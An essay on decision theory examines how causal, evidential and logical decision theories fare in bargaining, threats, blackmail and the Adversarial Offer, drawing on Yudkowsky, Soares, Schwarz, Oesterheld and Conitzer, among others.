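The rule protects whatever division an agent already regards as fair. A responder who thought its fair share was $1 would accept $1 every time, and a proposer would have no reason to offer more. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the $5 figure from more basic principles of decision.

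### Extending the rule to threats

Samin applies the same idea to threats and commitments generally. Let F be what the other side would get from a fair outcome, D what it gets if you give in to its demand, and B what it gets if you refuse. Giving in with probability p leaves it with pD + (1 − p)B on average. This is less than F if

p < (F − B)/(D − B).

For the $4 offer, the limit is 5/6. In Arbital's repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 every three rounds if cooperation breaks down. If one player demands 7 when 6 would be fair, the limit is 3/4. Arbital suggests giving in 74 percent of the time, which gives the demanding player 5.96 on average and the other player 3.74.

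Samin's main example is a game of Chicken. If neither driver swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each, and Samin treats this as the fair outcome. Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. If you swerve 97 percent of the time, that driver expects

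0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 it could have had from the coin toss. You expect −3.97. That is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving, but much better than the −100 you would get by never swerving.

The more one side would lose by carrying out its threat, the more often the other side can give in and still make the threat unprofitable on average. In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 by publishing and gain only $1,000 if paid. If the victim paid 99.8 percent of the time, the blackmailer would still be about $1,000 worse off on average than if it had made no threat.

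You need to know the other side's payoffs to do this calculation. If you know nothing about them, Samin recommends refusing outright. If you know something about them, you can give in with a probability low enough that you are sure the other side can't expect to gain from the threat.

### The rock that demands $9

In the demand game, a causal agent gets $1 against the rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock is a hard test for Yudkowsky's rule, under which an agent would write $1 about 55 percent of the time and expect 55 cents. The rock would "earn" $4.97 on average, slightly less than half the money.

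The lost 45 cents serves as deterrence if someone painted the rock to get $9 out of you, and is wasted otherwise. Yudkowsky makes an exception for natural features of the environment, saying you shouldn't refuse the "offer" of a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. Samin's post at first included advice to treat stones like any other opponent. Samin explained in the comments that "stone" meant a player with rigid behavior and known payoffs, and that an LDT agent would get out of the way of an ordinary boulder.

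An LDT agent must therefore tell natural obstacles from ones that someone made to exploit it, and its opponents have a reason to make this difficult. They can disguise themselves as something that doesn't reason about others, or send a representative who has no authority to negotiate. A commenter cited customer service staff whose job is to send people away with nothing. Another replied that the real opponent is whoever sent the representative, just as it is whoever painted the rock. This is right in principle, but the agent still has to find out whether there is such a person. A charging animal is a harder case. It may not be reasoning about you at all, yet evolution may have favored charging because other animals get out of the way.

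Ordinary consequences can also look like threats. A lender may say it will repossess your house if you stop paying, but doing so would be in its interest anyway. Samin agreed with a commenter that this isn't a threat in the relevant sense, and that an LDT agent pays its mortgage. To apply the test, you need to know what the other side would have done if it had no hope of influencing you.

### Can any agent do best in every game?

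King's *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that every agent does worse than some other agent in some version of the demand game. The argument starts with how any given agent X plays against the $9 rock.

- If X always writes $1, let the game be against a copy of X. Two copies in the same position must do equally well on average, so X can expect at most $5. A $9 rock playing in its place would get $9.
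- If X sometimes writes more than $1, let the game be against the $9 rock. X then averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it would always get $1.

Yudkowsky's rule, applied without the exception for natural objects, falls under the second case. The exception moves it to the first.

Critics replied that the first game rewards players for having a certain algorithm. Arbital's *Fair problem class* calls a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on an agent's choices and policies. Paying $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair in this sense, but paying only those who choose X because it comes first in the alphabet is unfair. An LDT opponent that yields to natural rocks, but not to agents who imitate them, treats two players differently even though both would always write $9. On this view, LDT can be the best theory for fair problems without winning that game.

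King answered that if playing against an LDT agent doesn't count as a fair problem, then LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent. Otherwise the defense is like calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat every tortoise. King also restated the argument to avoid the objection. In this version, the class of allowable problems can be any class, but an agent is allowable only if games against it belong to that class. The two cases then show that no allowable agent is best in every allowable problem.

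Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that their version of LDT appears to do best in fair problems when the agent's beliefs are accurate, and they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. One difficulty is a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular LDT agent. That agent always loses, even though the rules refer only to actions. The online discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* adds that even if one algorithm handles every fair problem well, real opponents can be unfair, and some may have a reason to get rid of a player for being too rational.

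The fairness reply doesn't help an agent that falls under King's second case. A rock pays everyone who writes $1, whatever their reasons, so an agent that often refuses loses money in a plainly fair problem. Defenders of LDT do better to say that it yields to natural rocks, which puts it under the first case, and to use the fairness reply there. King's argument doesn't favor CDT over LDT, because a causal agent also yields to the rock and falls under the first case.

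Causal and logical decision theory do differ in who can exploit them. Anyone who can visibly commit to $9 in time gets $9 from a causal agent. King accepts that the LDT agent in the example would refuse a player that turned itself into a "$9 rock" or built a robot to act like one. That agent gives $9 only to a natural rock, which no player can choose to become.

### Opponents that don't respond to your policy

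DiGiovanni's objection to fair commitments also applies to the probabilistic rule, because the other side may choose its demand regardless of your policy. A commenter on Samin's post makes the same point about threats, and adds that cooperation among targets might discourage threats but that other factors could encourage them.

We can estimate how many responsive opponents the rule needs. Suppose a share s of proposers would offer $5 to a responder who follows the rule and $1 to one who always gives in. The rest offer $1 regardless. Always giving in brings $1. Following the rule brings $5 from the responsive proposers and 55 cents from the others, which is better if

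5s + 0.55(1 − s) > 1.

This requires s to be above about 10 percent. A responder who always refused offers below $5 would need s to be above 20 percent. So the rule can be worth following even if most opponents ignore it, but the responder still has a 45 percent chance of getting no deal with each unresponsive opponent.

Programs that read each other's code can have the same problem. In DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Bob wants to avoid a demand that clashes with Alice's. He could read her program before choosing his own, but she may have written it to demand more from anyone who looked first, because people who look are more likely to give in. He could instead submit a program that lowers its demand when it detects a clash, but her program could demand more from programs with that feature. If Bob is willing to risk a conflict, he may prefer to commit without looking.

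LDT seems to offer another way out, because if Alice and Bob reason alike, Bob can treat his choice of a fair demand as settling hers too. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about other agents, or calculate with different shortcuts. In the commitment game above, EDT recommended staying flexible only if a similar agent made the same choice at least 62 percent of the time. Following the same theory doesn't guarantee that much similarity. DiGiovanni concludes only that a shared theory is not enough to rule out conflict.

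### Disagreements about fairness

Two agents who follow Yudkowsky's rule still lose money if they disagree about what is fair. A proposer who sincerely thinks the responder deserves $3 will fail to get a deal 29 percent of the time. The ultimatum game is simple enough that many people would settle on an even split. A commenter on Samin's post worried that in more complicated bargains, where ideas of fairness could differ much more, the rule might do almost as badly as never giving in.

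The agents could reduce these losses by revising their ideas of fairness after a refusal. But if an agent revises this way, others have a reason to start with extreme claims. Samin would allow such revisions among children who are learning to bargain with one another. Samin thinks an agent facing a true stranger probably shouldn't revise its view, and certainly not toward an unequal split.

The rule also fails if the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose the responder judges each offer separately, and the proposer starts at $1 and adds a dollar after every refusal. They always reach a deal by the time the offer gets to $5, but usually a bad one for the responder. With the acceptance rates in the table, the proposer expects about $8.33 and the responder about $1.67.

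Refusing every later offer except a fair one doesn't solve the problem. The proposer can then open with $1 and fall back on $5, which brings it about $7.20 on average. The responder could refuse every offer after the first, but it would miss deals when the proposer had a good reason to return, such as learning that its alternative was worse than it had thought. Samin suggests rejecting the opening offers, bargaining until the other side has made its best offer, and applying the rule only to that offer. The commenter who raised the problem pointed out that you often can't tell whether a better offer reflects new information or is a tactic.

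### The missing formal theory

CDT has well-developed methods for working out what an act would cause, but LDT needs to work out what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output it doesn't give. That supposition is logically impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equalled something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. They regard the problem as technical, and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may turn out to be contradictory.

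Arbital describes two partial methods. One is to add the algorithm's supposed output as a premise in a proof system and derive what follows. This works for programs that can read each other's code, but it gives strange results in some cases. The other is to draw a causal diagram with an extra node for the algorithm's output. Nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams, and they may only be able to represent the same algorithm running in two places, which would exclude a proposer who has only a rough idea of how the responder thinks.

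*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, also calls these suppositions "not yet mathematically well-defined" and proposes doing without them. Its agent uses a form of EDT that links beliefs about its own policy to beliefs about agents that work in similar ways, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

Because of this gap, LDT's supporters haven't derived some of the bargaining behavior they recommend. A commenter asked whether any formal version of LDT implied the outcomes in Samin's post, and another recalled Yudkowsky describing this as an open problem. An agent that follows the formula as written in Arbital's introduction can even surrender to a threat. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an opponent works out which policy an LDT agent will choose, and will inflict the $100 loss on both of them unless that policy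 is to cooperate unconditionally. Unconditional cooperation then has the best result of the available policies, so the agent chooses it. The agent gives in to an opponent that can predict its policy, much as a CDT agent gives in to one that can predict its act. Arbital's introduction says that a prudent agent should refuse, at least often enough to make the threat unprofitable, but that nobody has found a general way to derive this.

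## Does losing in bargaining show that causal decision theory is irrational?

A causal responder who accepts $1 in the ultimatum game does badly, but accepting wasn't clearly a mistake, because refusing would have left it with nothing. Its small share counts against CDT only if we judge its choice by the offer a different kind of agent would have received. Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale of boxes is a more serious problem for CDT, because the causal buyer loses money it could have kept by declining.

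Philosophers call the general objection "why ain'cha rich?", a taunt aimed at people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* defends taking both. One-boxers think they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think the million is either already there or not, so their choice can't affect whether they get it.

James Joyce gave an influential reply in 1999. As Oesterheld and Conitzer summarize it, the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem are fixed, and the causal agent makes the best choice given those contents, while the one-boxer does not. The one-boxer ends up richer only because the predictor rewarded its disposition to take one box.

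The same exchange can take place over the ultimatum game. A responder who predictably refuses anything below $9 gets $9 from a causal proposer, and can ask the causal responder, who gets $1, why it isn't rich too. The causal responder can answer that it got as much as it could from the offer it was given, and that the other responder's extra $8 was a reward for being disposed to refuse low offers.

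To turn the taunt into an argument against CDT, we need three premises:

1. In some bargains, causal agents predictably end up with less than agents who follow another theory.
2. Both kinds of agent face the same problem, and differ only in how they choose.
3. If a theory's followers predictably do worse than others in the same problem, the theory is wrong about which choices are rational.

### Do causal agents end up with less?

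Causal agents do earn less in some comparisons. When a causal proposer can predict the responder, an LDT responder gets $9 and a causal responder gets $1. But an EDT responder also gets $1, so the causal responder's loss doesn't support EDT, the theory people usually defend by asking "why ain'cha rich?"

In other cases, people who follow CDT do better than those who follow LDT. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT), the version of LDT that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. His choice cannot causally affect his father's, so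 CDT recommends against having children, and people who follow it have better lives.

A commenter objected that there could not consistently be a line of ancestors who all followed FDT and all faced this choice. The commenter added that if the link between father and son is only probable, FDT at least makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz had meant the link to be only probable, and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better. In another post, Schwarz describes a repeated bet on the Yankees in which followers of CDT consistently do better than followers of EDT. If doing better proved a theory right, these cases would support CDT.

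The premise is still true in the relevant bargains, where the opponent can predict or observe how the agent will respond.

### Do the agents face the same problem?

Schwarz argues that a difference in success is relevant only if the agents all face the same choice. In Schwarz's example, the host of a dinner for decision theorists lets everyone with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is no evidence for CDT.

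In the ultimatum game, the causal responder chooses between $1 and nothing, while the LDT responder chooses between $9 and nothing. If both were offered $1, the causal responder would leave with $1 and the LDT responder with nothing. If both were offered $9, both would accept. The causal responder gets at least as much from any given offer, so the LDT responder's whole advantage comes from receiving better offers.

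Defenders of LDT answer that the dinner host discriminates between theories, while the proposer cares only about what the responder will do. Anyone who predictably refused less than $9 would get the same offer, whatever their reasons. Like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, the proposer is acting in its own interest. This is a good reply to the charge that the game is rigged, but a proposer who acts sensibly can still leave a responder with no better option than accepting $1.

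Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist could deny that even Newcomb's problem is fair, if a fair problem is one whose outcome depends only on the agent's behavior. The outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A causal responder could likewise say that its outcome depends on an offer it can no longer influence. EDT's supporters could interpret "depends" in a third way, evidentially, and EDT would then often do better than FDT. Schwarz concludes that nobody has an independent test on which FDT always wins.

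Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the main argument for CDT, which is that taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. They object that this argument holds the prediction fixed, which is how CDT compares acts. Since every theory has its own way of comparing acts, they prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers obtain. That doesn't avoid the difficulty, because we still have to decide whether to compare all the agents who might bargain or only those who have received the same offer.

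A causal decision theorist can also measure success differently. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it has. One way to apply this to the ultimatum game is to compare what the responder gets with what it would have got by choosing differently. By this measure, a causal responder creates $1 each time it accepts an offer of $1, while a responder who refuses that offer forgoes $1.

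*Richness and rationality* (Bales, 2018) argues that "why ain'cha rich?" does not settle whether CDT is adequate. In bargaining, whether the two responders face the same problem depends on when the problem begins. If it begins when the offer arrives, they face different problems and the second premise is false. If it begins earlier, they may face the same problem. But if a causal agent can act at that earlier time, then under CDT, it should commit itself, and it avoids the loss. If it can't act then, it makes no choice at that time that could be irrational.

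### Can a good disposition lead to a wrong act?

Defenders of CDT can accept that being disposed to refuse low offers is valuable and still deny that refusing one is rational once it has been made. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit adapts an example from Schelling. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug is rational, even though what the man does under its influence is not.

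The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar defense of taking both boxes. It appeals to "conditional rationality", which judges a choice given the agent's present circumstances and ignores any mistakes that led to them. Taking both boxes is rational in this sense, even if the agent should have prepared for the problem. A causal responder may likewise have made a mistake before the offer by not signing a contract when it could, but accepting $1 is not another mistake.

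Schwarz's main example of this is blackmail. Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, they both suffer, so he would rather pay. She knows this and blackmails him. If she had known he was irrational enough to refuse, she would have left him alone.

Schwarz describes a case in which you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also accepts that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

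Whether refusing is the more successful policy depends on which agents we count. The table applies Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier example to 10,000 agents of each kind. In that example, the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of those who would refuse.

| | Agents who receive a threat | Each of them loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Would refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $9 million |

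Averaged over all agents, whether or not they are threatened, those who refuse to pay lose slightly less than those who pay. But among agents who have received a threat, those who refuse lose a thousand times as much as those who pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the right measure is the average over everyone. In their view, an agent should refuse even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer made a mistake, because it is good to be the kind of agent that refuses. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which situations it will face. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how good its choices are across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. Selfish causal agents generally do better on that test, although Schwarz admits he can't prove it is the right one.

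Another reply is that the victim may not know the threat is real. A commenter, dxu, argued that "you" might be a hypothetical version of yourself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing would then prevent the real threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Dxu's argument is more persuasive if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation. A causal agent that thinks it may be in the simulation has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, as in the earlier case of a program that can't tell a test from the real bargain. If the blackmailer only makes an educated guess, there is no simulated victim who could be in doubt.

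David Gauthier rejected the separation between dispositions and acts, and argued that we should evaluate whole plans instead of single decisions in problems like Newcomb's. Arbital takes a similar view, questioning how a useful pattern of choice could be irrational, and also argues that CDT makes agents work against themselves. Before the predictor arrives, a causal agent would pay $10 for a guard who will shoot it if it takes both boxes. If it got an unexpected chance after the predictor left, it would pay another $10 to send the guard away. Similarly, a causal responder would pay for a contract binding it to refuse low offers, then pay to cancel it if a low offer came anyway.

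This reversal is weak evidence against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a commitment can affect what goes into the box only if the agent makes it before the predictor examines the agent. EDT's advice reverses similarly when both boxes are transparent. It recommends making a commitment, before seeing the contents, to take one box, but recommends taking both after seeing them.

Schwarz suggests that an agent can get the benefits of a tough disposition by having different desires, without changing its decision theory. If Donald were so proud that he would rather ruin himself and Stormy than submit, he would refuse under CDT, and she would have no reason to threaten him. In the ultimatum game, a dislike of unequal splits has the same effect. If being a dollar behind felt slightly worse than losing $2, the responder would refuse even $4, and a causal proposer that knew this would offer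 $5. The responder never regrets refusing, because it prefers that outcome.

This remedy undermines the argument that CDT is wrong because tough responders do well, since some tough responders follow CDT. It doesn't show that a purely selfish agent would be wrong to follow FDT.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a buyer can take one of two boxes for $1 or take neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

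Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25 percent chance that the seller failed to predict it and put $3 inside. Buying is therefore worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

CDT nevertheless recommends buying. Let p₀ be the buyer's probability, before it chooses, that the seller predicted no purchase. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or no purchase, which has probability p₀ + p₂. For box 2, the probability is p₀ + p₁. The three probabilities add up to 1, so

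(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a 50 percent chance or better of containing $3. CDT values that box at

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. The buyer can't change what is in the boxes, so CDT doesn't let the choice of a box count as evidence that the box is empty. Once it has paid, the buyer takes that evidence into account and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

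A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer already knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and it expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. CDT therefore recommends paying the $0.20. The buyer could have kept all its money by refusing both offers, but it can't commit on Monday to refuse on Tuesday.

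The table compares these losses with those in bargaining and blackmail. The last column gives what the agent would get if it refused every deal from that point on.

| Situation | Following CDT brings | Refusing brings |
|---|---|---|
| Responder with an offer of $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Proposer facing a bound demand for $9 | $1 | $0 |
| Victim of blackmail | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Buyer in the Adversarial Offer | −$0.25 on average | $0 |
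| Buyer who can cancel the sale for $0.20 | −$0.20 | $0 |

In the first three rows, the critic has to imagine that the other side had treated the agent differently from the start. In the last two, the critic can point to a better option that the agent had when it chose, so Joyce's reply that the causal agent made the best of its situation is much weaker.

The seller also has a reason to create this situation, because anyone who can predict causal agents well enough can make money by selling them boxes. By contrast, nobody gains by giving away a million dollars, so you might never meet Newcomb's predictor.

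However, the Adversarial Offer doesn't show that accepting $1 in the ultimatum game is irrational. For the buyer, choosing either box is evidence that the other would have been better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this decision instability, and regards it as an open problem that requires a more general form of CDT but does not refute the theory. The ultimatum game has no such instability, because learning that it is about to accept $1 gives the responder no reason to refuse. Under EDT, the buyer should decline both boxes and the responder should accept the $1, so someone could reject CDT because of the Adversarial Offer and still concede in the bargains where a CDT agent would.

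*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post, describes a related way of extracting a sure loss from a CDT agent. A commenter similarly concluded that the method works in cases like Death in Damascus, but not in every case where CDT and EDT disagree. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same story to criticize CDT. The man values his life at $1,000,000, and someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he has a 50 percent chance of escaping. Under CDT he should not buy the coin, because he evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of his choice, and so acts as if he already had at least a 50 percent chance of escaping. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz says that most causal decision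 theorists would deny that CDT gets such cases wrong, and knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer.

### How defenders of CDT can respond to the sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five responses. A defender could say that the sale is impossible because nobody can predict a causal agent well enough. But the seller only has to do slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55 percent of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. CDT still values one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, and the seller gains

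$1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = 5.5 cents

on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, which would get it a full box half the time and a gain of 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never requires the coin, because a random choice between the boxes never has a higher causal expected value than the better box. A seller who can see the toss can also announce that she will empty both boxes if the buyer uses a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a causal buyer would pick a box without tossing and be predictable again.

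Another response is that the sale is possible but irrelevant, because CDT isn't meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this response to complaining that someone tested a car underwater. They have little to say against it, but doubt that many decision theorists will like it. The sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which CDT's supporters regard as one of its successes.

A defender could also accept that the agent loses money but deny that this makes its choices irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that rationality applies to individual choices, and that a sequence is rational if every choice in it is. The buyer can't make Monday's and Tuesday's choices at once. On this view, the certain loss of $0.20 does not show that paying it was irrational, given what the buyer expected to do on Tuesday.

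Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that justifies the buyer's change in attitude. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the box when the predictor examines the agent. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before either choice. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. They add that anyone who distrusts arguments about sequences still has to account for the original sale, which involves only one choice.

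A fourth response is to modify CDT, for example by allowing only ratifiable choices, which still look best to the agent once it knows it will make them. In the sale, the buyer has no ratifiable choice unless it can flip an unpredictable coin. If it knew it would take box 1, it would prefer box 2, and if it knew it would decline, it would expect both boxes to be full and prefer to buy one.

Another proposal is to follow the policy that CDT would have committed to at the start. This prevents the certain loss, because refusing both offers is a better policy than paying $0.20. But it doesn't help in the original sale, where there is no earlier choice. It can also make the theory's advice depend on an irrelevant decision. Suppose someone decides whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, the predictor examines them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The modified theory may recommend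 taking one box, because they would have committed to that on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, their first choice comes on Saturday, and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

A more promising change lets the buyer use several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set, box 1 is probably empty, and in another, box 2 is. If the buyer judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, buying either box seems likely to lose money, so it buys neither. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would also accept $1 in the ultimatum game, because accepting brings $1 under every set. A causal decision theorist can therefore fix the theory's problem with the sale without doing any better in bargaining.

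The remaining response is to give up CDT's core principle and adopt a theory that recommends taking one box. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT and think CDT needs at least substantial modification.

### Does competition select against causal agents?

Even if accepting $1 is rational, agents who accept it might lose out to agents who refuse. If agents who followed another decision theory consistently did better in competition, its supporters could claim that it is more successful in practice, not just in hand-picked puzzles.

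DiGiovanni, though sympathetic to taking one box, denies that there is a clear selection pressure of this kind. Causal agents can commit too, and an agent that acts as if it had influence when it has none ends up materially worse off. DiGiovanni adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust a program's behavior according to its rewards, favor CDT-like choices in problems like Newcomb's.

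DiGiovanni also doubts that everyday life contains many such problems. In one supposed example, a job candidate who is going to act boldly already has a confident manner, and the interviewer responds to it. DiGiovanni argues that resolving to be bold causes the candidate to look confident, so CDT recommends making the resolution.

Chris Leong replied that trying to become a certain kind of person is not the same as being one. A poker player who tries to look like someone who won't fold doesn't get exactly the same effect as one who really won't. The difference matters in bargaining if opponents can tell real toughness from an imitation. An agent that follows causal decision theory would then have to change itself before its opponents examined it, and would do worse if it could only control its expression.

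Vladimir Nesov questioned whether agents would start out with CDT and then replace it. An agent may have no definite decision theory before it adopts one, so the first it settles on could be something like FDT.

Economists who study the evolution of preferences suppose that selection acts on what individuals want, while individuals choose whatever best satisfies those wants. The ultimatum game shows why it matters whether others can observe these preferences. Suppose some responders are tough and refuse anything below $5, while the rest are causal agents. Whichever type earns more money becomes more common. Causal proposers know how common each type is, and recognize a responder's type with probability q. They offer $5 to a responder they know is tough and $1 to one they know is causal. When they can't tell, they offer $5 if more than 4/9 of responders are tough and $1 otherwise.

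When fewer than 4/9 of responders are tough, a tough responder earns 5q dollars on average and a causal one earns $1. When more than 4/9 are tough, a tough responder always earns $5 and a causal one earns 5 − 4q dollars on average.

| Chance that a proposer recognizes the type | Few are tough: tough, causal | Many are tough: tough, causal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0, $1 | $5, $5 |
| 10% | $0.50, $1 | $5, $4.60 |
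| 30% | $1.50, $1 | $5, $3.80 |
| 100% | $5, $1 | $5, $1 |

Toughness can spread from a small minority only if proposers recognize it more than 20 percent of the time. Once more than 4/9 of responders are tough, it keeps spreading if proposers have any chance of recognizing it. If proposers never recognize it, a tough minority dies out.

This process selects for visible refusals, not for a particular decision theory. A proud responder who follows CDT earns the same $5 as an LDT responder who refuses less than $5. Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced agents who follow CDT and care about what happens to others, and would build such an agent to succeed in a world like ours. The agents who lose are selfish, uncommitted and easy to recognize.

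Selection can also favor behavior that leaves everyone poorer. In the earlier game of simultaneous commitments to $9, suppose that some agents always commit and others never do. Those who commit spread until they make up 80 percent of the population, and everyone then averages $1.80 instead of $5.
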